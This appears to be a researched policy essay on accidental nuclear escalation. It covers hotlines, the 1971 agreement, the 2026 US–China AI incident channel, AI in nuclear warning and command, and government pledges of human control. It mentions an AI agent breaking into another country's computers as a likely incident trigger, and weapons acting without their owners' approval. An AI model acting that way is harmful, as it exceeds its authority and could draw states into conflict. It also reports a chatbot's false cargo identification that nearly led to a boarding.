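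A quick apology is only weak evidence that an incident was an accident. If 90 per cent of states would promptly admit an accident, and 30 per cent of deliberate attackers would pretend to have had one, an admission lowers the odds of an attack from 8 to 1 to 8 to 3, or 73 per cent. Grounding all drones of that type where the victim can see it is far more convincing, because it would spoil a real attack. If half of the honest states would do this but only 1 in 50 of the liars, the odds fall to 8 to 75, or about 10 per cent. India reportedly took a similar step in 2022 when it shut down its missiles, but this would have reassured Pakistan only if Pakistan had known about it.

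Something like the second case occurred on the night of 9–10 September 2025, when about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, and President Donald Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake. The Polish government insisted that it was deliberate, largely because there were so many drones. The public evidence does not settle the question. NATO aircraft shot down some of the drones, and Poland called the allies together for consultations. The drones had killed no one, and neither Poland nor its allies attacked Russia, even though Poland believed the incursion was deliberate.

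### From a misfire to a nuclear launch

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more violent because of an act that one side did not intend, or did not expect others to see as escalation. A misfire would lead to nuclear retaliation only if several things went wrong in sequence.

| Link | What could break it |
|---|---|
| A weapon mistakenly hits a nuclear-armed state, its forces or an ally | Testing, limits on where the weapon can fly, a working self-destruct device |
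| The victim believes the attack was deliberate | Its own radar data, surviving wreckage, a quick and credible admission |
| The victim strikes back | Few deaths, time to wait, a response short of force |
| The fighting spreads to nuclear forces, or to the radars and command posts that serve them | Agreed limits on targets, a ceasefire, keeping nuclear and ordinary forces apart |
| A leader decides that a nuclear attack is coming, or that waiting means losing the ability to answer one | Independent sensors, submarines that can survive an attack |
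| The leader orders a launch | The leader's own doubts, advisers who object |

The fourth link is the escalation of conventional fighting into a nuclear crisis. Since 2020, Russia's published policy has allowed nuclear use in response to attacks on facilities that its nuclear forces need to retaliate. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed long-range bombers in June 2025, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have been preparing a nuclear strike. Russia might have been more alarmed if the drones had come from the United States, which does have them.

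Preparations for war can weaken safeguards at the fifth link. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, retell an example from Sagan's *The Limits of Safety*. When the US Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles on to alert at Malmstrom in Montana, only one launch control centre was working and the missiles had no coded locks. A single crew could physically launch them, though it had no authority to do so. A false missile warning would also be much harder to dismiss at this stage than it was for NORAD's officers in 1980.

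If each of the last five links had a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, one misfire in 100,000 would lead to a nuclear launch. In a crisis, every link becomes more likely for the same reasons, because leaders expect an attack, forces are on alert, and nobody wants to look weak. If each chance rose to 1 in 3, one misfire in 243 would lead to a launch. These figures are invented and the real ones are unknown, but they show why an average over peaceful years is a poor guide to the risk during the worst week of a crisis.

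Kempkey and colleagues use a similar chain to ask how smaller wars might draw in great powers. They multiply the frequency of such wars by the chance that great powers join on opposite sides, the chance that this creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that nobody relieves the pressure. Autonomous weapons can create this pressure by misidentifying a great power's forces and hitting them. During the Cold War, the superpowers backed opposing sides in dozens of wars, none of which became a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high throughout and that people managed it, helped by regular contact, decisions that took hours, some distance between the superpowers and their clients, and a shared sense of where the nuclear limits lay.

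That is plausible, but the record can't prove it. The product of several probabilities is close to zero if any one of them is, so the same history would also fit a world in which the pressure was usually weak. The paper is more convincing on what AI could change, since faster decisions and weapons that act without their owners' approval would erode at least two of those four protections. Even so, Kempkey and colleagues think the increase in risk may be small.

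A misread accident can also help end a war. Iranian leaders treated the destruction of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 as deliberate, and some historians think the prospect of open war with the United States helped persuade them to accept a ceasefire with Iraq about two weeks later. A crisis can also begin without any weapon being fired. 24ur's *Umetna inteligenca skoraj povzročila tretjo svetovno vojno* reports that in 2026 American forces planned to board a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo.

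### Hotlines and the 1971 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for written messages in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, USS Liberty, killing 34 people. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. President Lyndon Johnson sent planes from a carrier to investigate and used the line to tell Moscow their purpose, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war. Some survivors still believe that Israel knew the ship was American, but Johnson did not have to resolve that question to prevent a misunderstanding with Moscow.

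In September 1971, the two superpowers signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. It has no end date. Its main promises are short and specific:

- Each side will keep improving its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.
- If an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident could lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, the side responsible will tell the other at once and try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it.
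- Each will tell the other if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war.
- Each will give notice of planned missile launches that go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

The most useful word in the text is "unexplained", because a government does not have to know what failed, or admit fault, before it sends a warning. But the duty to report accidents covers only nuclear weapons. A swarm of conventional drones that strayed over a border would at most fall under a vaguer clause about avoiding misunderstanding.

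India and Pakistan have similar arrangements with similar gaps. A 2005 agreement requires notice of ballistic missile tests but leaves out cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, so it did not apply to the 2022 BrahMos launch. The direct line between the two armies could be used for any incident, but India did not use it on the night of the launch. The line worked well in May 2025, when the Pakistani officer in charge of operations called his Indian counterpart and they agreed to stop firing, but by then both governments wanted to stop. In 2022, India would have had to disclose an embarrassing accident before it knew the whole story.

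Governments may also agree to share information and then fail to do so. After Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack in 1995, the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would compare warning data. The two countries signed the terms in 2000, but the centre never opened, partly because they could not agree on tax and legal liability.

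A government can promptly admit an accident without a treaty, and Kuwait fared better by doing so than Iran did by denying its mistake for three days. Kuwait kept its alliance, while Iran's denial led to lawsuits, protests at home and lasting disbelief. The comparison is imperfect, because Kuwait had harmed an ally and killed nobody. A government facing an enemy may fear that an admission will invite demands for compensation or make it look weak. It may also not know that its own weapon was responsible, especially if the weapon was out of contact.

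### The US–China channel for AI incidents

China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008, but China has not answered when it was needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese analysts sometimes compare crisis hotlines to seat belts for reckless drivers, arguing that the United States might sail and fly even closer to China if it thought a phone call could resolve a collision.

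On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" with China. SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's statement the next day was almost identical but kept the term AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both statements, neither of which defines an incident.

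The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* were thinking mainly of civilian accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and hire technical staff to do it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

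Others have proposed something closer to a military hotline. An article in Lawfare imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the United States might want to tell the Chinese military that the drone's actions were unintended. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has suggested a dedicated military line for AI incidents, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. Officers could use it to report that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Like the word "unexplained" in the 1971 agreement, the last category would let a country report an incident before its engineers had finished investigating.

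In the first hour after a misfire, nobody may know whether AI was involved, because what went wrong is usually the question that takes longest to answer. Three days after the Kuwait shootdown, commentators were still unsure whether a missile battery or a pilot had fired. If officers had to establish that software was at fault before using a channel reserved for AI incidents, they would call too late. It would be safer to report any launch or attack that the government did not order, whatever the cause.

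The channel has produced few public results so far. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on direct alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

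Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its summary, China promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent spoke to the press about human control of military decisions. None of these accounts reports that the channel has opened or carried a message.

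Regular meetings may matter more than the hotline. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing group modelled on the talks that American and Chinese officers have held since 1998 about encounters at sea. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. The maritime talks did not get China to answer the phone in 2023. But officials who had met several times to discuss minor incidents would at least know whom to call about a serious one, and what evidence the other side would want to see.

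## AI in nuclear warning and command, and the promise of human control, 2018–2026

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed the principle that people must stay in control of nuclear weapons. Their promises differ in scope, and several cover only the decision to use a weapon. The known uses of AI come before that decision, in processing sensor data and intelligence, where an error could lead a person to give a valid order based on false information.

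### Where AI is in use

The clearest public account of American practice is the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The federation, a policy institute founded by atomic scientists, held a workshop for 30 specialists from government, universities and research institutes. They agreed that AI was already part of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of it was rule-based automation ("classic AI"), such as programs that combine data from several command centres to warn of an attack. They thought the armed forces were probably exploring machine learning too, but could not tell whether anyone was considering generative AI, which produces new text or images.

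Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. The two accounts seem to conflict, but they may be based on different definitions of AI. The United States has had AI in its warning system for decades if rule-based programs count, but there is little public evidence of this if only machine learning does.

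Later statements by American commanders do not settle the matter. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate in March 2025 that his command needed data scientists and saw ways to "bridge the gap" towards using AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that most of the work still lay ahead. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to interpret large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) treats this as a sign of rapid adoption, but Correll names no system in the quoted passage, and Strategic Command has many duties besides watching for missiles.

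| Function | Reported American use | What public evidence does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning and signal processing | Rule-based programs and other narrow tools sort and combine data | How much of this work learned models do |
| Satellite images | Machine learning does much of the first sorting, and the images later inform targeting | Whether a model ever proposes a nuclear target |
| Upkeep | AI helps to model how warheads age, and specialists want it to predict faults in NC3 equipment | How widely NC3 crews use it |
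| Advice to leaders | Commanders say they want faster decision support | Any AI adviser in a president's nuclear briefing |
| Launch orders | None | Any plan to let AI give one |

Much of the American system is also too old to run modern AI, according to the specialists at the workshop. They saw this as a chance to decide where AI belongs before engineers design the replacements.

Even less is known about Russia. In December 2024, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its land-based missile forces, said it was impractical for now to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons. He said his forces were introducing AI to automate some routine work, but that nobody had fully studied the technology. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) quote him in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Russia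 is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself to its target. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018. Su and colleagues do not think any state yet has an autonomous nuclear weapon in service.

China is building a network of warning satellites and radars, including some designed to detect stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. Su and colleagues found nothing that directly connects AI with this work, but the network could make launch on warning possible. In 2020, Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, claimed that China could already retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed. If that is true, Chinese officers face the same time pressure that makes AI attractive to American officers.

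Governments keep these systems secret, so a lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring. Secrecy can also create fear. Participants in the American workshop thought China and the United States each assumed the other was bringing AI into its nuclear forces.

### What governments have promised

Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, suggested in mid-2021 that the White House rule out AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers defence officials finding the idea "weird", though an official commission on AI had recommended much the same thing that year. McGuire believes the promise of human control got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government's main statement of nuclear policy, partly because the people writing it had more important issues to argue about.

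The Arms Control Association has collected the main statements.

| Who | When | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use |
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | Human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
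| United States | October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same range of actions, including those that end nuclear use |
| United States and China | November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US Congress | December 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a 2024 UN resolution | Support for human control over decisions on nuclear use, and a call for all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |
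| China | November 2025 | Humans bear ultimate responsibility, and "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control |
| India | February 2026 | Human control of "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
| Russia | May 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement, with strict oversight by the top leadership |
| United States | May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

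The association lists no pledge by Israel or North Korea. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, which makes a pledge awkward. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow orders given in advance.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022. It covers actions that inform a decision, so it should also cover the warning system and intelligence reports, but Shanahan points out that it never mentions AI. The American–Chinese statement is much narrower and covers only the decision itself. It is also less formal than many accounts suggest. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, and each government then published its own summary containing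 the same sentence. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk, "I wouldn't call it an agreement," though he counts it as a diplomatic win.

The American law has a different gap. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, the checks on orders, or the need for human action in carrying out a president's decision. Because the section deals with what happens after that decision, a president who acted on a false warning would not breach it. As a statement of policy, it also bans nothing. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by banning federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

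Russia has been the most resistant to spelling out what human control means. In December 2024 it told the UN that human control was an important limit on military AI, but objected to putting terms like "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. Its May 2026 promise leaves it free to decide what a "decisive role" means. As far as outsiders know, even Perimeter would meet that standard, since leaders had to enable the system and a crew gave the order.

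Some countries without nuclear weapons dislike the principle for another reason. In 2023, the United States removed a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons from its draft declaration on military AI before asking other states to sign. According to Su and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states had worried in private that the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate.

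On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that NC3 systems that use AI remain under human control and never start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. Kimball said in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had still held no sustained talks on how to put a human "in the loop" in practice. They also cannot check each other's promises, because the evidence would be in software that each side keeps secret.

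### What the person in the loop gets to see

Every false alarm of 1979–1983 reached people who could reject it. The promises of human control would keep such people in place, but how much that helps depends on the information they get from the machine.

In a hypothetical crisis, satellites detect 500 sources of heat in one night. A machine-learning model discards 480 as fires, gas flares or sunlight, marks 15 as uncertain and labels five as missiles. A second program combines those five with intelligence reports and produces a summary that reads "probable attack, high confidence". A third program picks three suitable responses from the war plans. The president reads the summary, hears the three responses and chooses one.

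A human has made the decision, as the American–Chinese statement requires, but programs chose the evidence, the wording and the options. If the 15 uncertain sources contained evidence that the satellite was malfunctioning, the president would never know. The 2022 promise comes closer to covering this case, because sorting the data informs the decision. But it does not specify whether a person must do the sorting, check a sample of it, or only be able to switch the program off.

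The change from paper to AI could also come in steps that each seem harmless. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, describes such a series in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). American presidents now have a binder of reference material on nuclear options, known as the Black Book. The same pages could appear on a tablet, then as three-dimensional displays, then with links to databases. The tablet could next offer information the president seemed to want but had not asked for, and finally recommend actions, with arguments for and against each. Long thinks each step might be reasonable but probably adds risk, because researchers know little about how advanced AI affects human judgement.

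Another open question is how much control humans would keep after the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi imagines a president, some decades from now, approving a single option to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. Autonomous systems already in the region would then carry out the individual attacks without further approval. He stresses that no American nuclear weapon works this way now. McGuire thinks a human must make the first decision, but expects commanders to delegate many later ones, perhaps some to AI. Some of the promises would permit this because they refer to "the decision" as if there were only one.

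Human control can weaken even when the rules stay the same and a person formally remains in the loop. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* explains how automation bias can turn that person from someone who makes the decision into someone who watches the AI make it.

Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports about an enemy's army, and the summary might later become part of a nuclear briefing with no mention that AI wrote it. The president's staff could then truthfully say that no AI was involved in the warning system. He wants officials to disclose any generative AI behind the assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort, and leaders would at least know which claims to question, though it would not help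 them find the error in the few minutes available.

Kimball proposes physically separating the software that helps with early warning from the equipment that launches weapons, and keeping AI from selecting nuclear targets. The separation would prevent a machine from launching on its own false alarm, but a person could still believe the alarm and order the launch. That is the more likely accident as long as governments keep their promises of human control.

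### Why testing cannot prove a warning model safe

Engineers could try to make the machine's output trustworthy. Satellites have recorded many real missile launches, as Long notes, so a model can learn what a launch looks like. But nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack. A model would have to learn to recognize one from simulations, which reflect what their designers think an attack would involve.

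Su and colleagues report a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to provide enough data to train a model. The Cuban Missile Crisis and the false alarms of the Cold War amount to perhaps a dozen cases, most involving equipment that no longer exists.

Suppose that engineers nevertheless want to show that a program gives a dangerous false warning no more than once in ten million trials. The calculation works as it did for autonomous weapons, where a developer needed about 30,000 clean trials to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*, because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*) for a small failure rate *p*, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. For a rate of one in ten million:

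*n* ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30,000,000

If one of those trials fails, the engineers need about 47 million trials in total to support the same claim.

A computer running one simulated trial a second could finish 30 million in less than a year, but the formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If engineers made 30 million trials by slightly varying 1,000 basic scenarios, they might have little more evidence than 1,000 trials provide, which would support a claim of only about 3 in 1,000.

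A scenario missing from the simulation is a worse problem. Suppose the simulation leaves out one kind of crisis that occurs on average once in 1,000 years, and the program gives a false warning in half of those crises. That alone would cause a false warning once in 2,000 years on average. The program could still pass every simulated trial, because none would include that crisis.

Experience in real use has the opposite problem, since it is realistic but far too short. No false alarm led a country to launch nuclear missiles between 1960, when the first occurred, and 2026. Treating each of those 66 years as a trial gives an upper limit of 3/66, or about 4.5 per cent, on the annual risk of such a launch. The record is consistent with a very safe system, but also with one that would start an accidental war every few decades. Showing from experience that the annual risk was below one in ten million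 would take 30 million years without an accident or any change to the system.

Testing can still reveal faults, even if it can't prove that none remain. The specialists convened by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 described current AI as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. They recommended testing the people and the AI together instead of the model alone. The federation has also published a proposal to run such tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and with attackers trying to corrupt the data. These tests could expose a crew that accepts everything the screen shows, but they are slow and need trained people, so running 30 million of them would be impossible.

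### A maximum acceptable risk

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that governments should agree on a limit for the risk of an accidental nuclear launch, for example one in 10,000,000 a year, instead of relying on the promise of human control. Each country could use any mixture of people, old computers and AI that kept the whole system below the limit.

They take the idea from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators at first told companies which safety devices to install. A 1975 study began to estimate how likely different accidents were, and the regulators relied more on such estimates after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 they had set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. To explain this approach, the regulators compare a rule that requires a skydiver to have a ripcord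 or an automatic device with one that requires only that the parachute open above 5,000 feet.

Engineers would check a warning system against the ceiling by drawing an event tree. The tree starts with a fault, such as an AI program reporting missiles that do not exist, and branches at each safeguard that could catch it. The example below follows one path through the tree, uses invented numbers, and ends with the leaders' decision.

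| Step | Frequency or chance |
|---|---|
| AI reports a false attack | Once a year |
| Other systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 |
| Operators check the original data and miss the error | 1 in 100 |
| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 1,000 |
| All of these happen | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

This method makes 30 million tests of the whole system unnecessary. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 trials without a failure would be enough to check each of the two middle safeguards. Designers can also use the method to see where another safeguard would help most.

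But multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is the chance of failure when the earlier steps have already failed. Suppose the operators' screen uses the same software that failed in the previous step, so they miss the error half the time instead of once in 100. The result rises to 1 in 200,000 a year, which is 50 times the ceiling. The engineers would learn this only if they tested the operators on errors that the other systems had already missed.

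The last number is the hardest to justify. Showing that leaders would wrongly launch no more than once in 1,000 times would require about 3,000 realistic crises in which real leaders believed that missiles were coming. Barrett and colleagues had only the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and used an average probability of one-third. Using one-third in the last step would raise the total to about 1 in 30,000 a year. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate for inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, 0.9 per cent a year, is 90,000 times Saltini and Pan's ceiling, and it does not include any risk added by AI.

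Saltini and Pan concede much of this. They accept that such methods deal poorly with human behaviour and organisational culture, and that reactor regulators kept some fixed rules for this reason. They also accept that countries may be unable to measure the risk with confidence, or may decide that one in ten million is still too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

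Their comparison with reactors is weaker than they suggest. Regulators can inspect a reactor, collect failure records for pumps and valves from many similar plants, and publish the results. Rival nuclear powers would have to take each other's calculations on trust, and a government under pressure to show that its new system was below the ceiling could choose favourable assumptions for the steps that nobody can test. A nuclear command system, unlike a reactor, also has an enemy who studies its safeguards and looks for a way around them.

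The number therefore does little to show that a system is safe. Like Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, the event tree is more useful for comparing two designs. Checking Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, requires only that kind of comparison. But even a comparison could mislead, because AI might change how readily leaders believe a warning.

### The case that AI would make nuclear war less likely

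The strongest supporters of AI in early warning don't want it to launch weapons. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because he expects AI to greatly improve warning and detection while the president keeps the launch decision. Long argues that American computers already process the infrared and radar data with little human help. A learned model could compare a new signal with many past launches and combine the sensors' reports faster. He accepts that the model might raise its own false alarms, but considers the added risk "likely modest" compared with the present system's.

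He gives no figures for either system, so his claim is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. It is still a fair challenge to critics, who sometimes compare AI with a perfect human crew. The present system has displayed a test attack as real and random numbers as missiles. A model trained on thousands of examples of sunlight on clouds might have filtered out the Soviet false alarm of 1983 before Petrov saw it.

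Fewer false alarms would not reduce the risk in proportion, however. The invented warning system described earlier has 200 false alarms and one real attack in a century, so an alarm has a 1 in 201 chance of being real. If AI removed nine in ten of the false alarms, the chance would rise to 1 in 21. If leaders had previously launched in response to 1 in 10,000 false alarms, the expected number of mistaken launches would have been 0.02 a century. If they then became ten times more likely to believe an alarm, they would launch in response to 1 in 1,000 of the remaining 20, and the expected number would still be 0.02. AI would reduce the danger only if their trust grew less than tenfold. A sensible leader would still wait at odds of 20 to 1 against a real attack, but automation bias makes people more likely to trust the alarm.

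Long also suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence about an enemy's readiness and submarine patrols to the sensor data. This might help in calm times, when quiet bases would cast doubt on an alarm. In a crisis, the same intelligence would point towards war and make a false alarm more convincing. NORAD's old rule for confirming an attack had the same weakness.

The second benefit would be time. Vaddi thinks AI could save a few minutes in combining intelligence, which would matter a great deal to a president deciding whether to attack or wait. In Blair's schedule the president has about seven minutes, so even two more would be a large gain. But AI can only shorten the work that people do with the data. Radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so the radar evidence would still arrive after the president's first briefing.

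Faster analysis also might not give the president more time to decide. Some specialists at the 2025 workshop feared that it would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. At the 2026 meeting, one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives diplomats and officers time to talk. But a president who wants ten minutes may look indecisive if everyone in the chain of command expects answers in seconds.

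AI may do more good in less dramatic jobs, such as finding new routes for messages after an attack has destroyed some communication links. That would reduce the fear of losing command of the forces, which is one of the main reasons to launch early. AI could also track maintenance and stores, where mistakes have been serious. In 2007, the US Air Force flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country without knowing that the warheads were real. Long also thinks AI might prevent errors like the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on misidentifying the building.

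The same ability to find patterns in sensor data could help one country locate another's missile submarines and mobile launchers. Because those forces can survive an attack and retaliate, leaders can wait before deciding to launch. According to Su and colleagues, two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported in 2018 that concern was growing in China and Russia that AI would threaten their mobile missiles. In a 2024 report, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, warned of a similar danger to American submarines. A country that expects to lose its forces in a first strike has a reason to adopt launch on warning. AI that makes one country's warnings more reliable could therefore make its rival quicker to fire, even if the rival uses no AI.

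### Under what conditions?

SIPRI, the Federation of American Scientists and Shanahan all accept that AI could make some nuclear work safer, but they also agree that having a human in the loop is not enough. They set different conditions because each worries about a different way disaster could happen.

Su and colleagues, writing for SIPRI, focus on relations between states. They want nuclear-armed governments to tell one another which uses of AI they find threatening, specify which steps people must control, and set standards for testing and regular review. They also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which could be easier to agree on while none are in service. Theirs is the only one of the three approaches that directly addresses a rival's fear of losing its submarines. It also depends most on cooperation, which they admit is hard to get because the nuclear powers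 distrust one another.

The Federation of American Scientists sorts uses of AI by how much harm an error could do and how much time people have to catch it. Its 2026 report recommends starting with maintenance, logistics, finding software weaknesses, and initial image sorting. Any move from these tasks towards advising leaders would need a new review and new tests. This guards against the gradual change Long describes, in which no single step looks important enough to stop.

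The federation's publications disagree about early warning, the use that matters most. Participants in the 2025 workshop classed it as low-stakes when rule-based programs combined the data, but became more worried when they considered generative AI. A memo the federation published that June lists early warning among the uses with "significantly higher stakes", because officers must judge the output quickly and a mistake could be disastrous. In a 2026 paper, Long considers the added risk modest. The disagreement is partly due to the publications covering different kinds of AI. For learned models, the memo's argument is more persuasive, because an early warning program is most likely to receive unfamiliar data during a crisis, when nobody has time to check its output.

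Shanahan is the most cautious about the system as a whole. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, safety and scientific research, and accepts that it might improve early warning. But he thinks the danger of speeding up nuclear decisions or reducing human involvement in them probably outweighs the benefits. He wants studies of every system that could influence a nuclear decision, including ordinary intelligence tools, and bans where the combined effects prove too dangerous. Such studies would catch problems that a review of NC3 alone would miss, but they would be a huge task, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems. He also concedes that no current simulation can reproduce the whole network in a real crisis. He would keep today's language models out of intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. Researchers have begun to test such models in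 simulated crises.

Unlike the other two, the federation's 2025 workshop stressed that before adopting AI to give leaders more time, a government should compare it with alternatives such as a change of doctrine. The United States could, for example, drop the option to launch on warning and rely on its submarines to retaliate. A president would then have hours instead of minutes to decide, and would usually recognize a false alarm when no warheads arrived. Defenders of prompt launch would object, but the change would give leaders far more time than any improvement in software, and nobody would have to prove that a warning model was safe.

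## Language models in real and simulated crises, 2024–2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and had come from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It resembled the danger Shanahan had described a year earlier, that AI-written text would enter official briefings without readers knowing its origin.

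A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The chatbot builds its answers from these predictions, so it can write a false statement as fluently as a true one. Engineers call such false statements hallucinations.

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how they handle a nuclear crisis. These simulations mainly test what a model does once it has the facts, whereas the ship case was an error of fact.

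### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

The information about the ship's cargo manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered this information into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

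Four people told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called off the boarding.

| Step | What happened | What could have caught the error |
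|---|---|---|
| The analyst questions the chatbot | It misidentifies the cargo | Comparing the answer with the manifest and the intercepts |
| The analyst has AI write the report | The claim takes on the standard form | A note that the finding came from a chatbot, with the evidence for it |
| The analyst circulates the report | It reaches officers who treat it as ordinary intelligence | A review by a second analyst |
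| Commanders plan the boarding | Armed personnel get ready and aircraft take off | Separate evidence about the cargo |
| Officials re-examine the report | They find the error and stop the operation | This check worked |

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has published which checks took place before the last one. An earlier check may have missed the mistake. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that the officials who caught it went back to the original data and found that it did not support the identification. It is unclear whether a rule required them to do this or somebody became suspicious. If a rule required it, the case supports the view that Brown and the two senators took of NORAD's false alarms, that the safeguards worked. Otherwise, it looks more like the luck that Sagan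 worried about.

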